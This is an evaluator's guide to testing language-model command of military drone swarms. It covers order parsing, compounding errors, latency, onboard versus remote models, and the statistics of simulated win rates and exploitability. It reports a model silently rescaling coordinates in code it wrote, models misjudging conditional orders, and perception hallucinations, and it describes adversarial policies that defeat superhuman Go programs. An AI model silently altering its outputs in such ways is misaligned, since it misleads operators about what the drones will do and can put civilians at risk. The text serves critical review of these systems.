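Designers can let the model write free-form output, usually program code, or restrict it to a fixed list. Ameri and colleagues' system allows 13 actions and nine targets: five drones, three teams and the whole group. *SkySim* (Shibu, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) allows only a list of coordinates. A separate program reads the list, and the swarm holds its position if the list is malformed or any point lies outside the permitted space. In simulation, the model placed up to 30 drones correctly in every simple shape the researchers requested.

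Testers can check every command on a short list, a program can reject anything that is not on it, and each command can have one fixed read-back sentence. None of this is possible with free-form code. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which one model silently rescaled the map coordinates in the code it wrote, which shifted every drone's route. The team then moved the allocation and dispatch of drones into a fixed tool that the model can call but not rewrite.

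Some orders don't fit a list. Yuan and colleagues' parser has no field for "this is an urgent medicine delivery", so the urgency never reaches the route planner. In a strike mission, the lost phrase might be "there may be children at the farm". A list can also force a choice the commander never made. Ameri and colleagues' model confused "abort", which makes a drone land or return, with "suspend", which makes it hover. An operator who just says "halt" could get either. Free-form output can express conditions and combinations that the designers did not foresee.

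Many systems now combine the two by letting the model reason in free text but act only through defined commands. This seems the better choice for drones that carry weapons, since an order that the software cannot express causes delay, while a wrong one may kill people. If the software cannot match part of an order to a command, it should return that part to the operator instead of dropping it. Defined commands can still be unsafe, so some limits have to be enforced outside the model.

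### What four recent tests measured

In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) had ten operators direct three simulated drones that had to map a disaster zone, find survivors and keep up a radio link. Their system, LLM-CRF, succeeded in 94% of trials, compared with 11% for direct use of a language model.

Several things changed between those two figures. The direct version used the basic Qwen-14B-Chat, a small model even then, without the team's reference material or worked examples. Adding these without a human check raised success to 62%, and the rest of the gain came when operators could correct the plan before the drones flew. Half of the failures without a human check came from wind zones that appeared during the mission, which an operator with a weather alert could avoid. Human review clearly helped, but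 partly because the operators had information the model lacked. Operators without a language model still succeeded in 87% of trials, even though they had to write the code by hand, which few real drone crews do. Every trial also used the same mission, so the study measured planning more than the understanding of orders.

UAV-SwarmAgent has a similar limitation, because it was tested with only one fixed sentence for each type of incident. The software turns a sentence, such as a request to check some houses for fire, into routes for up to five simulated drones. It found the incident in 244 of 255 missions (96%), but this is weak evidence of how it would handle another operator's wording. In five of the 11 failures the model sent no drone near the incident, and in the other six a drone flew over it but the image checker did not report it.

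How a test is scored matters as much as the orders it includes. Ramos Silva and Burke's first mission asks the model to take off, hold for about ten seconds and land. Under their original scoring, which ignored the hold, eight of 11 models passed at least 90% of the routine missions on one of the two autopilots. Only one did when they counted the hold. A reviewer should list every part of an order and check which parts the score covers. An ordinary script also passed all the routine missions on that autopilot, and was faster. The models were more useful when the order left something for them to work out, such as flying to the nearest hospital, which succeeded in 37 of 51 trials. The researchers did not test ambiguous orders.

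Language models have particular trouble with conditional orders. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) gave six models control of ten simulated drones, with no human involved during the mission. In one task, the drones had to collect sensor readings and water a field only if it was dry or hot enough. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected all the readings in nine of ten runs but made the right decision in only four, fewer than the five or so expected from guessing. GPT-5.2 tended to water too often and DeepSeek too seldom. GLM 4.7 decided correctly every time. Ten runs is a small sample, and newer models have since appeared, so the type of mistake is more informative than the ranking. The order "Hold fire unless the launcher moves" has the same structure as the watering rule, and an error in either direction could be serious.

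*OrbitTAMP* (2026), a study of spacecraft commands, offers a better way to test understanding. Its testers chose the intended meaning of each command first and then used templates to write the command, so they knew the right answer exactly and didn't need a language model as a judge. One of their test sets changed the sentence structure but kept the same planning vocabulary. A test officer could use the same method for drone orders and add recordings of real commanders, whose wording is less regular than a template's.

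### How small errors add up

A success rate of 98% per order sounds high, but a mission contains many orders. If each order has the same chance $p$ of being right and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in $n$ orders is

$$1 - p^n$$

At 98% accuracy per order, the chance of at least one mistake in a mission with 20 orders is $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$, or about one in three. At the Swedish system's 70%, the chance is more than 80% with only five orders.

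To reduce the risk of a mistake in 20 orders to 1%, the software could make only about one mistake in 2,000 orders. After $n$ orders without a mistake, a tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly $3/n$, so showing that the software is this reliable would take about 6,000 orders without a mistake. None of the four studies comes close to that number.

Real mistakes are rarely independent. A noisy radio may spoil five orders in a row and then none for a week. At the same overall error rate, fewer missions would then contain a mistake, but those that did would contain several. Testers should therefore report results per mission as well as per order.

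Read-back can help a lot. If it caught nine in ten mistakes, the 98% system would let through one mistake per 500 orders, and about one mission in 25 would contain an uncaught mistake. But read-back catches some kinds of mistake better than others.

### One ambiguous order

Suppose the 12-drone group has found the rocket launcher near the village. The commander says, "If it moves, follow it with two drones and tell me when it is clear of the village." The commander wants two drones in case one loses sight of the launcher, and uses "clear" to mean about 500 metres away, far enough that a strike could not hurt anyone in the village.

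The speech recogniser writes "with to drones", and the language model wrongly changes this to "drone two". The software reads back, "Drone two will follow the launcher and report when it is clear of the village." The commander immediately replies, "No, two drones." The software assigns drones two and five and reads back the corrected order, and the commander confirms it.

The second misreading remains, because the model still takes "clear of the village" to mean outside the village boundary on its map. The commander heard the phrase in both read-backs and had no reason to object, since those were the commander's own words. Twenty minutes later the software reports that the launcher is clear of the village, when it is 40 metres past the last house. The commander still has to approve any strike, but may now do so believing that the village is safe. The log doesn't reveal the misreading, because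 it shows an accurate corrected order, a valid command and a person's confirmation.

The commander would probably have caught this mistake if the read-back had given the software's interpretation: "Drones two and five will follow the launcher. I will report when it crosses the village boundary, 40 metres from the nearest house." A line on the map would make the mistake even easier to see. Sautenkov and colleagues' system already shows the planned waypoints before the drones leave, but they have not tested whether operators notice wrong ones. To find out, a test officer can plant wrong interpretations, pair some with read-backs that repeat the commander's words and others with read-backs that give distances and places, and count how many of each the operators stop.

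## Checking how plans reach the drones, and how fast

Even when the software interprets an order correctly, other programs may change the language model's plan or drop part of it before it reaches the drones. The plan may also arrive after the situation has changed. A language model is too slow to fly a drone, so designers combine it with faster controllers. These systems differ mainly in which part, if any, is trained by reinforcement learning: the language model, a second network that shares its decisions, or the controllers below it.

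### How the model's answer becomes a command

*Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, by Zou, Ding and colleagues, presents COA-LLM, which connects ordinary models such as OpenAI's o1-mini to a simulated battle using only text and no training. "COA" stands for "course of action", a military term for a possible plan. Software writes out the position, type and condition of every friendly unit and every enemy unit in view. The model replies with a list of commands to move, attack or transport, and a short justification. A parser extracts the commands from the text and passes them to the units' controllers. Each unit carries out its latest command until it finishes or receives a new one.

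The parser also handles five kinds of mistake. If it cannot read the reply, it requests another. If a command is malformed, names a unit not on the list of survivors, or requires something the unit cannot do, the parser logs and ignores only that command. If a coordinate lies outside the map, it moves the point to the nearest permitted one. These rules keep a simulation running, but the last one could send a real drone to a place neither the commander nor the model chose. Such repairs can be common. In one comparison, 12.6% of commands from GPT-3.5, an old model, contained values outside the permitted range, compared with 0.26% for o1-mini. A reviewer should therefore ask how many commands the software repaired or dropped, and whether the operator could see when it did so.

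Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A2C-LLM*, used rewards to correct the language model itself. In their game, a team of drones tries to catch another team of drones, the runners, before they reach protected zones. The small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, receives a text listing the zones and their importance, its own drones, and the runners' positions and speeds. It produces one plan that assigns each drone to capture a particular runner, guard a zone or stand by. A checking program repairs the plan where it can and otherwise orders the drones to hold. Conventional guidance software steers the drones during the chase.

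Each round ends with a reward for runners caught and zones protected, minus penalties for unusable output. A second and much smaller network, the critic, predicts the reward to expect from the situation. Training then uses the difference between the two:

$$A(s,a) = r - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward that plan $a$ received in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is the critic's prediction. If the difference is positive, training makes similar plans more likely. Almost any plan wins an easy round, so the prediction is subtracted to avoid reinforcing a plan just because its round was easy.

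*RALLY* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a swarm cover target areas in groups of three or more while a pursuer hunts the drones. Each drone has its own copy of the language model, which reads a text description of the drone's surroundings and proposes a target area. A separate small network, trained by reinforcement learning, then gives the drone a role. A commander puts its own gain first, a coordinator balances its gain against the team's, and an executor mostly follows the others. Neighbouring drones exchange their proposals and roles, and the model uses these to choose a final area. Below the model, one controller keeps the drones in formation and away from obstacles, and an ordinary autopilot flies each drone.

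To train the role network, the researchers first collected role suggestions from GPT-4o, a larger model, so that training did not have to start from random guesses. The network then learned from rewards for covering areas in formation and penalties for collisions and for the pursuer's interference. Because the reward belongs to the whole team, a mixing network combines an estimated value $Q_i$ for each drone's role into a team value $Q_{\text{tot}}$, under one condition:

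$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

A better role for one drone can never lower the estimate for the team. Each drone can therefore choose its own role in flight, without comparing all 6,561 combinations of three roles across eight drones. In one case Wang and colleagues describe, the model had made drone six a commander, and the network changed it to a coordinator but kept its target the same. A reviewer should ask for a log of such changes, since the model's explanation may describe a decision that the network has since changed.

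In *Hierarchical decision-making for UAVs' game via LLM enhanced multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the training to the controllers. In their system, LLM-MATD3, the language model analyses the whole game and gives each drone its own task. Software encodes the task as a vector, a list of numbers, and feeds it to the controllers. MATD3, a reinforcement-learning method for several agents at once, trains the controllers to act on both the assigned task and each drone's own observations.

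The vector carries the model's instructions directly to fast controllers, but people cannot read it, so the log should record each task in words beside its vector. A controller may also learn to ignore the vector if ignoring it earns just as much reward. A reviewer can test for this in a simulator by giving a drone the vector for a different task and checking whether the drone flies differently.

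Designers can also limit how much the model's answer changes a drone's behaviour. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) describes defender drones whose software gives every possible pursuit a value, which a language model can raise or lower. At high authority, the model can rule out a pursuit by setting its value to zero. At low authority, it can at most halve the value, so the pursuit remains an option. The lower setting limits the damage from a bad answer, but it also prevents the model from calling off the pursuit of a civilian drone, even if it has recognised the drone correctly.

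### What the simulations found

The published results for all four systems come from simulations.

| System | Size of the test | Simulator | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' COA-LLM | 335 units, mostly small drones, against 49 | Built in Matlab, 900 km wide | An assignment algorithm and reinforcement learning | The algorithm scored best, with o1-mini close behind |
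| Bao and colleagues' A2C-LLM | 12 drones against 7, and up to 40 against 30 | Their own, 1 km wide | The Hungarian method, random choice, and models with other or no training | Caught 98% of weak runners in the 12-against-7 test |
| Wang and colleagues' RALLY | 8 to 11 drones and one pursuer | A simple flat world, then a flight simulator with real autopilot software | One reinforcement-learning system and two based on language models | Highest average reward over 30 rounds |
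| Dong and colleagues' LLM-MATD3 | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | "Significant improvements" in win rate, without figures |

The comparisons with conventional software are the most informative, but their results conflict. Zou and colleagues and Bao and colleagues both tested their systems against versions of the Hungarian method, a 1955 procedure that finds the best overall pairing between two lists, such as drones and targets. The method outscored every language model in Zou and colleagues' battle. In Bao and colleagues' main test, it caught 94.6% of the runners, slightly fewer than the trained language model. Training probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Without it, Bao and colleagues' model caught 18.6% of the runners, and the software could carry out 57% of the model's plans.

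The Hungarian method is also limited in practice because it can only pair a unit with a target. Zou and colleagues therefore had to send their early-warning aircraft and drone carriers along preset routes, but a language model could direct them as well.

A system that does well on average can still fail badly in some rounds. When the runners varied their tactics, Bao and colleagues' language model caught all of them in 52% of 50 rounds, compared with 10% for the Hungarian method. But the model caught none in 4% of the rounds, which never happened with the Hungarian method. A commander who has to protect a village might reasonably prefer the Hungarian method despite its lower average. Bao and colleagues suggest using the language model first and keeping a conventional algorithm as a fallback.

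The language models in Zou and colleagues' simulated battle also tended to lose more of their own units than the two conventional methods did. DeepSeek's V3 model often ignored nearby targets and sent units straight at the enemy's main site, with heavy losses. The Chinese military experts mentioned earlier made a similar complaint about the same model, so the problem doesn't seem limited to this simulation.

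RALLY's performance held up when the researchers enlarged the swarm from eight drones to 11, while the competing reinforcement-learning system did much worse. Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that two stages of model reasoning earn more reward than one, but it assumes, rather than shows, that the extra reasoning improves decisions. These results don't establish how the systems would do against a real enemy, partly because a win rate depends on the simulated opponent. Some of them also leave out the time the language model needs.

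### The time budget

The delay between an event and the drones' response to it has four parts:

$$T = T_{\text{sensing}} + T_{\text{communication}} + T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{execution}}$$

Sensing is the time it takes to get a camera picture or position report ready for the model. Communication is the time it takes to send that data to the model and the plan back to the drone. The model's response time lasts until the checking software has accepted a complete answer. Execution is the time a drone needs to start carrying out the plan, for example by turning round. If a person has to approve the plan, the time this takes is a fifth part of the delay. During the total delay $T$, a drone or target moving at speed $v$ covers a distance of $vT$.

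*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, found the same conflict between slow models and fast control loops in several fields, including self-driving cars and communication networks. Bao and colleagues measured the delay for drone swarms in unusual detail. On a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card, their model took 11.7 seconds to plan for four drones against three, and 19.1 seconds for 12 against seven. Checking the plan took less than 0.06 seconds. Their drones fly at up to 15 metres per second, so they could travel 176 to 287 metres before the plan arrived, in an arena one kilometre wide. The Hungarian method took less than 0.05 seconds, in which a drone would fly less than one metre. Bao and colleagues estimate that better hardware and a compressed model could cut the delay to about seven seconds, in which a drone could still fly 105 metres.

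This delay did not affect the simulated drones, because each plan took effect at the start of its round. In one variation, runners sometimes appeared within 250 metres of a protected zone. A runner flying at 15 metres per second would cover that distance in less than 17 seconds, before a plan that took 19 seconds to produce was ready. The model's advantage over the Hungarian method therefore depends partly on planning time that real defenders might not have.

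RALLY's models took 14.5 to 17.6 seconds on a faster graphics card. The simulated drones move at no more than one metre per second, but the possible target areas are only eight metres apart, so a drone could pass one or two of them before the model produced its destination.

How much a delay matters depends on the decision. Zou and colleagues' system issues new orders only every 30 seconds, but its battlefield is 900 kilometres wide. A jet flying at 250 metres per second would cover 7.5 kilometres in that time, less than 1% of the width. The 12 drones in the running example could also wait a minute for new search areas, but not during a pursuit.

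A reviewer can also work backwards to set a time limit for the model. Suppose the drones are following the rocket launcher at 10 metres per second, and a plan is useful only while the launcher is within 50 metres of its reported position. The drones then have five seconds to act on that position. If the camera picture takes one second, the radio 0.2 seconds and the drone's turn another second, the model has 2.8 seconds to produce a plan. A2C-LLM would take much longer than that.

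Yuan and colleagues' system would come close, as it turns a sentence into a flight path in under three seconds. Its language model only interprets the order, and conventional algorithms do the planning. Limiting the model to this role did not seem to hurt performance, since the system succeeded in more than 97% of medium- and long-range missions between 2,000 pairs of airports.

An average response time is not enough for such a test, because the harm comes from the slowest answers. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, was slow in Zou and colleagues' battle, and its response time varied with the load on the company's servers. Bao and colleagues measured only five runs for each size of swarm, too few to reveal rare long delays. A test officer should record the time at every step, use the hardware and the number of drones planned for real missions, and keep the simulation running while the model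 computes its answer.

Designers can save time by calling the model less often. *PEACE* (2026) describes a drone agent that calls the model once for a whole plan instead of before every action, but an early mistake then affects more of the mission. Updating less often can also hurt performance by itself. When Zou and colleagues lengthened the interval between GPT-3.5's decisions, its average score fell steadily.

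Plans also need an expiry time. If each plan includes the time of the picture it was based on, the drones' software can reject plans that are too old. Lost messages are harder to handle, because a drone may have received a command even if its confirmation never came back. *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, 2026) describes a hobby project in which the control program never resends a movement command, because the drone might carry it out twice.

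### The claim of ten updates a second

A Chinese system reported in 2024 seems to avoid these long delays. Chen's *J-20 designer arms electronic warfare drones with generative AI* describes a language model, developed jointly by the Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute and Northwestern Polytechnical University, that commands drones to attack enemy radar and communications. Test results suggested that it made better decisions than reinforcement learning or experienced people. According to The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones*, the system adapts its strategy up to ten times a second. That allows a tenth of a second per update, less than a hundredth of the time A2C-LLM needs for its fastest plan.

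The Decoder gives this rate of ten times a second for a whole chain of steps. Reinforcement learning processes the sensor data, software converts the result into words, the language model makes a decision, and more software turns the decision into control commands. The article does not specify whether the language model produced a new answer that often or only the steps around it ran that fast.

Longer answers also take longer to generate. Bao and colleagues' model generated at most about 65 pieces of text a second, or six or seven in a tenth of a second. That may be enough to pick an item from a short list, but not to write a plan for 12 drones. A different model on faster hardware could be faster, so the Chinese figure is possible, but it probably refers either to very short answers or to something other than the language model.

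Gorpynich's toy drone reports its height and heading ten times a second, but Claude, the language model flying it, works far more slowly. Each step of the flight took nine seconds, including 5.6 seconds for Claude's thinking, according to *Dev let Claude fly a $100 sensorless drone with no floor plan* (Downing, 2026).

*Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) reports that software on a drone that keeps its distance from people and vehicles recognised objects 9.96 times a second. The language model's verdicts on those objects all came from storage, so the software never called the model during the test flights. In *Intelligent Multi-UAV Navigation in ITNTNs* (2026), a language model on each drone works out new settings once a second, while a trained controller acts on the latest approved settings 20 times a second.

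These are all sensible designs, but a vendor could advertise the faster figure for any of them. A reviewer should ask how often the language model itself produces a new answer and how old the information behind that answer is. If several copies of a model take turns, for example, the system could issue ten plans a second, each based on information that is five seconds old.

The Chengdu institute has since co-written the COA-LLM study, which cites a web page accessed in March 2025. Decisions in that study were 30 seconds apart, 300 times as long as the 2024 figure. That does not disprove the earlier claim, because directing a jammer is a very different job from directing 335 units. But outsiders would find the claim hard to check because, according to The Decoder, the model's training data included classified combat logs and weapons inventories.

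### A large remote model or a small one on board

The largest models need more computing power and memory than a small drone can carry, so they must run elsewhere and depend on a radio link. A small model can run on the drone but can do less. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, predicts that armed forces will combine the two.

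Small models do substantially worse than the best large one. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) gives overall scores for nearly 40 models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone scenarios. The best model, with 235 billion parameters, answered 83.55% correctly. Llama 3.2, with three billion, scored 62%, and other small models scored around 70%. Many of these models are no longer current, and choosing an answer from a list is easier than directing a drone. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs have built a more realistic test, Drone-Bench, in which models must use a flying drone to find and follow something. Such a test should reveal more about timing, because the target can move while the model is still working out a response.

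Running the model on board can make responses faster or slower. It avoids the trip to a distant computer, and *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey, lists shorter delays among its advantages, along with better protection for sensitive data. But a drone's chip is weaker, so the model can take longer to produce a response. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) reports that a model with 11 billion parameters took more than 31 seconds on average on a laptop-class graphics chip. In 31 seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel 465 metres. Calling the model too often made missions fail, although a separate fast controller kept the drone stable.

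A smaller model isn't always faster either. Wang and colleagues ran four sizes of the same model family on one graphics card. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, took 15.5 seconds, and the largest, with seven billion, took 15.4. The smallest used far less memory, which matters on a drone. Reviewers should measure response times on the chip the drone will carry.

A radio link adds little delay when it works. In Gorpynich's project, a status request and the drone's reply took 0.051 seconds over Wi-Fi. The greater problem is that an enemy can jam or exploit the link. If the model runs remotely, communication time then has no upper limit, and the drones may never receive the plan.

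GovAI concludes that neither small nor large models yet match human drone operators. Small models are fast enough for some tasks but cannot handle many complex battlefield decisions. Large models can assess complicated situations, but they are too slow for many tasks and have not proven reliable when conditions change. GovAI expects it to take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best fit on most drones. This forecast covers only whether a drone could carry such a model, not whether the model would respond quickly enough or perform well in the field.

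In a combined system for the 12 drones, a large model at the ground station might assign the search areas while small models on board interpret the camera images. *Intelligent Multi-UAV Navigation in ITNTNs* simulates a similar division for up to 30 drones, with a 122-billion-parameter model on a high-altitude platform and a nine-billion-parameter model on each drone. The simulation assumes that the onboard models deliver new settings every second, but Bao and colleagues' much smaller model took more than 11 seconds to write a plan on a desktop computer.

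If jamming cuts the link in such a system, the small models may have to make decisions that the large one used to make, just when the operator can no longer correct them. Good results for the complete system do not cover this situation, so a reviewer needs separate results for the drones working on their own, with the same orders and time limits.

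## Setting up simulated fights and reading win rates

Most of the evidence that language models can choose good tactics comes from simulated fights. Researchers and vendors usually report the results as a win rate, the share of fights a system wins against a stated opponent. To judge a win rate, a reviewer needs to know what counted as a win, how many fights there were and, above all, who the opponent was.

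### The rules of a simulated fight

Researchers call these fights confrontation games and usually model them as partially observable stochastic games, in which neither side sees everything and chance affects what happens. *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) lists the parts of such a game. For the hunt for the rocket launcher, they could be as follows.

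| Part | Meaning | In the launcher hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Players $i$ | Those who make decisions | The software directing the 12 drones, and the launcher's crew |
| State $s$ | The complete, true situation | Every position and battery level, including the launcher under the trees |
| Observations $o_i$ | What each player learns about the state | Camera pictures for the drones, engine noise for the crew |
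| Actions $a_i$ | What each player can do | Search, follow or wait; drive or hide |
| Transitions $T(s' \mid s, a)$ | The probability that the players' actions turn state $s$ into $s'$ | The chance that a drone loses its radio link behind the hill |
| Rewards $r_i(s, a)$ | Each player's points | Points for finding the launcher, minus points for flying over the village |
| Stopping rule | When the fight ends | The launcher is found or escapes, or 30 minutes have passed |

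At each step, both sides receive their observations and act, and the transition rule then produces the next state and the rewards. This repeats until the fight ends. Under the 2024 definition, the game stops after a fixed number of steps, while *NashDreamer* (2026) uses terminal states, which end the game. Drone simulations often combine the two and end a fight when one side has no drones left or time runs out.

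A win rate depends on how the study defines a win. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Confrontation with High Uncertainty*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained robot pursuers without a language model. The pursuers win if they catch more than half of the evaders, or if the evaders fail to reach a target point before time runs out. They won about 90% of fights with 20 to 40 robots, against evaders that all used the same fixed steering method. Pursuers who catch six of ten evaders therefore win even if the other four reach the target. That definition is reasonable for a game of tag, but not for defending a hospital against drones, where those four would have hit the building.

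### A high score and a strategy that is hard to exploit

A win rate describes the results of one strategy, $\pi$, against one opponent, $\sigma$:

$$w(\pi, \sigma) = \Pr(\pi \text{ beats } \sigma)$$

The vendor chooses the $\sigma$ in a brochure. A real enemy who has studied the system will look for the $\sigma$ that makes $w$ as small as possible, which game theorists call a best response. Exploitability measures how much an opponent can gain this way. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games, gives the general definition. For a fight with equal sides and no draws, it simplifies to:

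$$E(\pi) = \frac{1}{2} - \min_{\sigma} w(\pi, \sigma)$$

A strategy with an exploitability of 0 wins at least half of its fights against any opponent, while one with an exploitability of 0.5 loses every fight against at least one opponent.

Suppose system A beats system B in 80% of fights, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 80%. Each vendor can truthfully advertise an 80% win rate against a competitor, but each system also loses 80% of its fights against the other competitor. Each system therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.3 and an average win rate of 50% against the other two, so none of the three is best. An armed force that buys A for its 80% win rate will lose 80% of its fights if the enemy has C. It would do better to own all three and pick one at random before each fight, because it would then win half of its fights whichever of the three the enemy used.

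Even a system that plays better than any human can be highly exploitable. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically against KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go, and the opponent won more than 97% of the games. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well, and human experts could learn to do the same. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried three defences. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents. Go should be an easy case, since its rules never change and both players see the whole board.

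Testers can't try every possible opponent, so they have to estimate exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could win against a program. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes one way to do this for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers froze a copy of their playing program and trained a second program only to beat it. The second program gained about one point per round against an early copy, and less against better-trained copies. Testers can do the same with a drone system, but it takes a long time if the language model is slow. If each fight needs ten plans and each plan takes 15 seconds, 10,000 training fights take about 17 days on one computer. The result is also only a lower limit on exploitability, because a better-trained opponent might find weaknesses that this one missed.

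### How many fights are enough

Suppose a system wins 40 of 50 fights. Its observed win rate $\hat p$ is 80%, but with other random events it might have won 36 or 43. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives the range of true win rates that fit such a result. For $n$ fights and 95% confidence, with $z = 1.96$, it is:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

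For 40 wins in 50 fights, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so a competitor with 36 wins (72%) could easily be just as good. Halving the interval takes about four times as many fights. A tester needs roughly 1,100 fights with each system to have a good chance of telling a true win rate of 80% from one of 75%.

Small tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), no frontier language model won any of its ten games of Connect Four against a conventional search program, but zero wins in ten is still consistent with a true win rate of up to 28%. The study reports Wilson intervals and has the players switch sides halfway. More drone studies should do both.

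The interval accounts only for chance. It assumes that the fights are independent and that future fights will resemble the tested ones. If all 50 took place on the same map against the same opponent, the range of 67% to 89% doesn't apply to a different map or opponent. If a controller comes from a single training run, the 50 fights measure only that copy's performance, and a second run might have produced a worse one.

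### Three published contests

*Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander*, the ground-vehicle study mentioned at the beginning, is the best documented of the three. Two teams of five vehicles fight in a simulated arena measuring 30 by 16 metres, with obstacles that block movement and sight. Vehicles can hit each other from one metre away, and a vehicle that is hit stays in place as another obstacle. The fight ends when all the vehicles on one team have been hit or after 2,000 steps of 0.1 seconds each. A vision-language model describes an overhead image, and a smaller language model then gives each vehicle a task and a destination. Both models learned from plans made by a rule-based program.

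The abstract advertises a win rate of "over 80%". These are the win rates of the blue team under four kinds of command.

| Command of the blue team | Against an enemy using rules | Against an enemy using reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 58% | 72% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67% | 56% |
| One vision-language model | 67% | 71% |
| Vision-language model and language model | 83% | 80% |

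The new commander scores highest in both columns, but the other rows give reason for caution. Reinforcement learning beat the rules in 67% of fights, and the rules beat reinforcement learning in 72%, so these results don't show which of the two is better. When both teams used the same method, blue still won 58% and 56% of fights. Either the blue team had an advantage or the numbers are very noisy. The new commander always played blue, so an advantage for that side would have raised its scores. Swapping the teams for half of the fights would have shown whether blue had an advantage.

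The win rates are likely to be noisy, because the researchers ran only ten experiments for each pairing. Ten fights that each end in a win or a loss can only give multiples of 10%, so the 83% must have been calculated some other way, and a reviewer should ask how. If the 80% means eight wins in ten fights, its 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 94%.

The researchers also tested the system without the separate language model. Its win rate fell from 83% to 67% against the rule-based opponent and from 80% to 71% against the reinforcement learning opponent. The drop against both is encouraging, though ten experiments are too few to establish its size.

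The win rates do not fully reflect the winning system's perception errors. The study reports hallucination rates of 24% and 21% for the system's description of the arena, and the system sometimes gave wrong positions when vehicles stood close together. It could still win because every vehicle in the arena was a friend or an enemy. If a school bus were also present, the same errors could kill children without lowering the win rate. The system also took about 15 seconds per decision, long enough for a vehicle at its top speed of two metres per second to cross the whole arena.

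Two of the same researchers later tried to reduce the effect of this delay in *Robust MLLM-Based Decision Making for Swarm Confrontation Under Uncertain Constraints* (Wang and Chen, 2026). Their system uses a multimodal model, which combines several kinds of input, to plan for a whole swarm when information is unreliable. The software predicts the vehicles' paths to make up for the time the model takes to answer. The abstract reports a higher win rate than the baselines and "strong adaptability and robustness", but gives no figures.

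Prediction works well as long as the enemy keeps going the same way. Suppose a target moves at 10 metres per second and the model needs five seconds to produce a plan. If the target turns at a right angle just after the picture is taken, a straight-line prediction will be about 70 metres off when the plan arrives. A reviewer should ask how the win rate changes when opponents turn often, and how large the uncertainties in the tests were.

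In the third contest, a language model helps control the enemy drone. *Frequency Point Game Environment for UAVs via Expert Knowledge* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes UAV-FPG, a simulation in which one drone tries to keep its radio link to a base station while another jams it. Reinforcement learning handles the jamming and much of the defence. The language model, Spark Max from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, plans the jammer's flight once per round, using the jammer's positions and rewards from the previous round. This is meant to give the defended drone a tougher opponent in testing.

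The jammer earned an average reward of 2,257 with the language model, compared with 1,812 when it flew a fixed triangle and at most 1,900 with the two conventional planners. In five training runs, its lead over the fixed paths was much larger than the variation between runs, so the lead is probably real. But the jammer earns part of this reward for being near the other drone, and the game is not zero-sum, so the jammer's gain need not be the other drone's loss. The defended drone scored slightly better against the language model (2,006) than against the triangle (1,965). It did worst (1,414) against a jammer steered by a reinforcement-learning method called MASAC, which earned the lowest reward of all the jammers. MASAC therefore seems to have been the tougher opponent if the purpose is to put the defended drone under pressure.

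Two other comparisons are weaker than they sound. The complete defence scored 2,006 and a simpler learned defence scored 2,003, so the scores are too close to rank them. The study also reports that the overlap between the two drones' frequencies decreased "substantially" during training, but it fell from 54.46% to 53.69%, while the jammer's success rate rose.

The journal published the referees' comments on UAV-FPG, which are a good model for anyone reviewing such a system. One referee found that the interference formula was physically wrong because it subtracted powers on a logarithmic scale. Others asked for conventional baselines, repeated runs and more modest claims. Yang and colleagues called the formula a writing mistake and corrected it, added the baselines and the five runs, and limited their claims to the simulator. In a preprint, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had written that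 their jammer "more closely mirrors the complexity of real-world application scenarios". Many studies in this field are available only as preprints, which referees have not yet corrected in this way.

### A test plan for the reviewer

Before the first fight, the test officer should define a win and set the number of fights and the stopping rule. Otherwise the officer may be tempted to stop when the score looks good.

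The opponents should be of different kinds. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Construction Approach of LLM-empowered Tactical Wargame Decision-making Agents*, name four conventional ways to build a wargame player: behaviour trees, which work through a branching list of conditions and actions; finite state machines, which switch between fixed modes; heuristic search, which looks ahead through promising moves; and deep reinforcement learning. Playing against one of each is a better test than playing against four versions of the same program. An opponent that acts at random is useful only for checking that the system works at all. In *RuleSmith* (2026), a model with eight billion parameters and one with two billion both won 100% of their games against random play, so the score couldn't show which was better. Bao and colleagues' 98% for A2C-LLM also came against weak runners.

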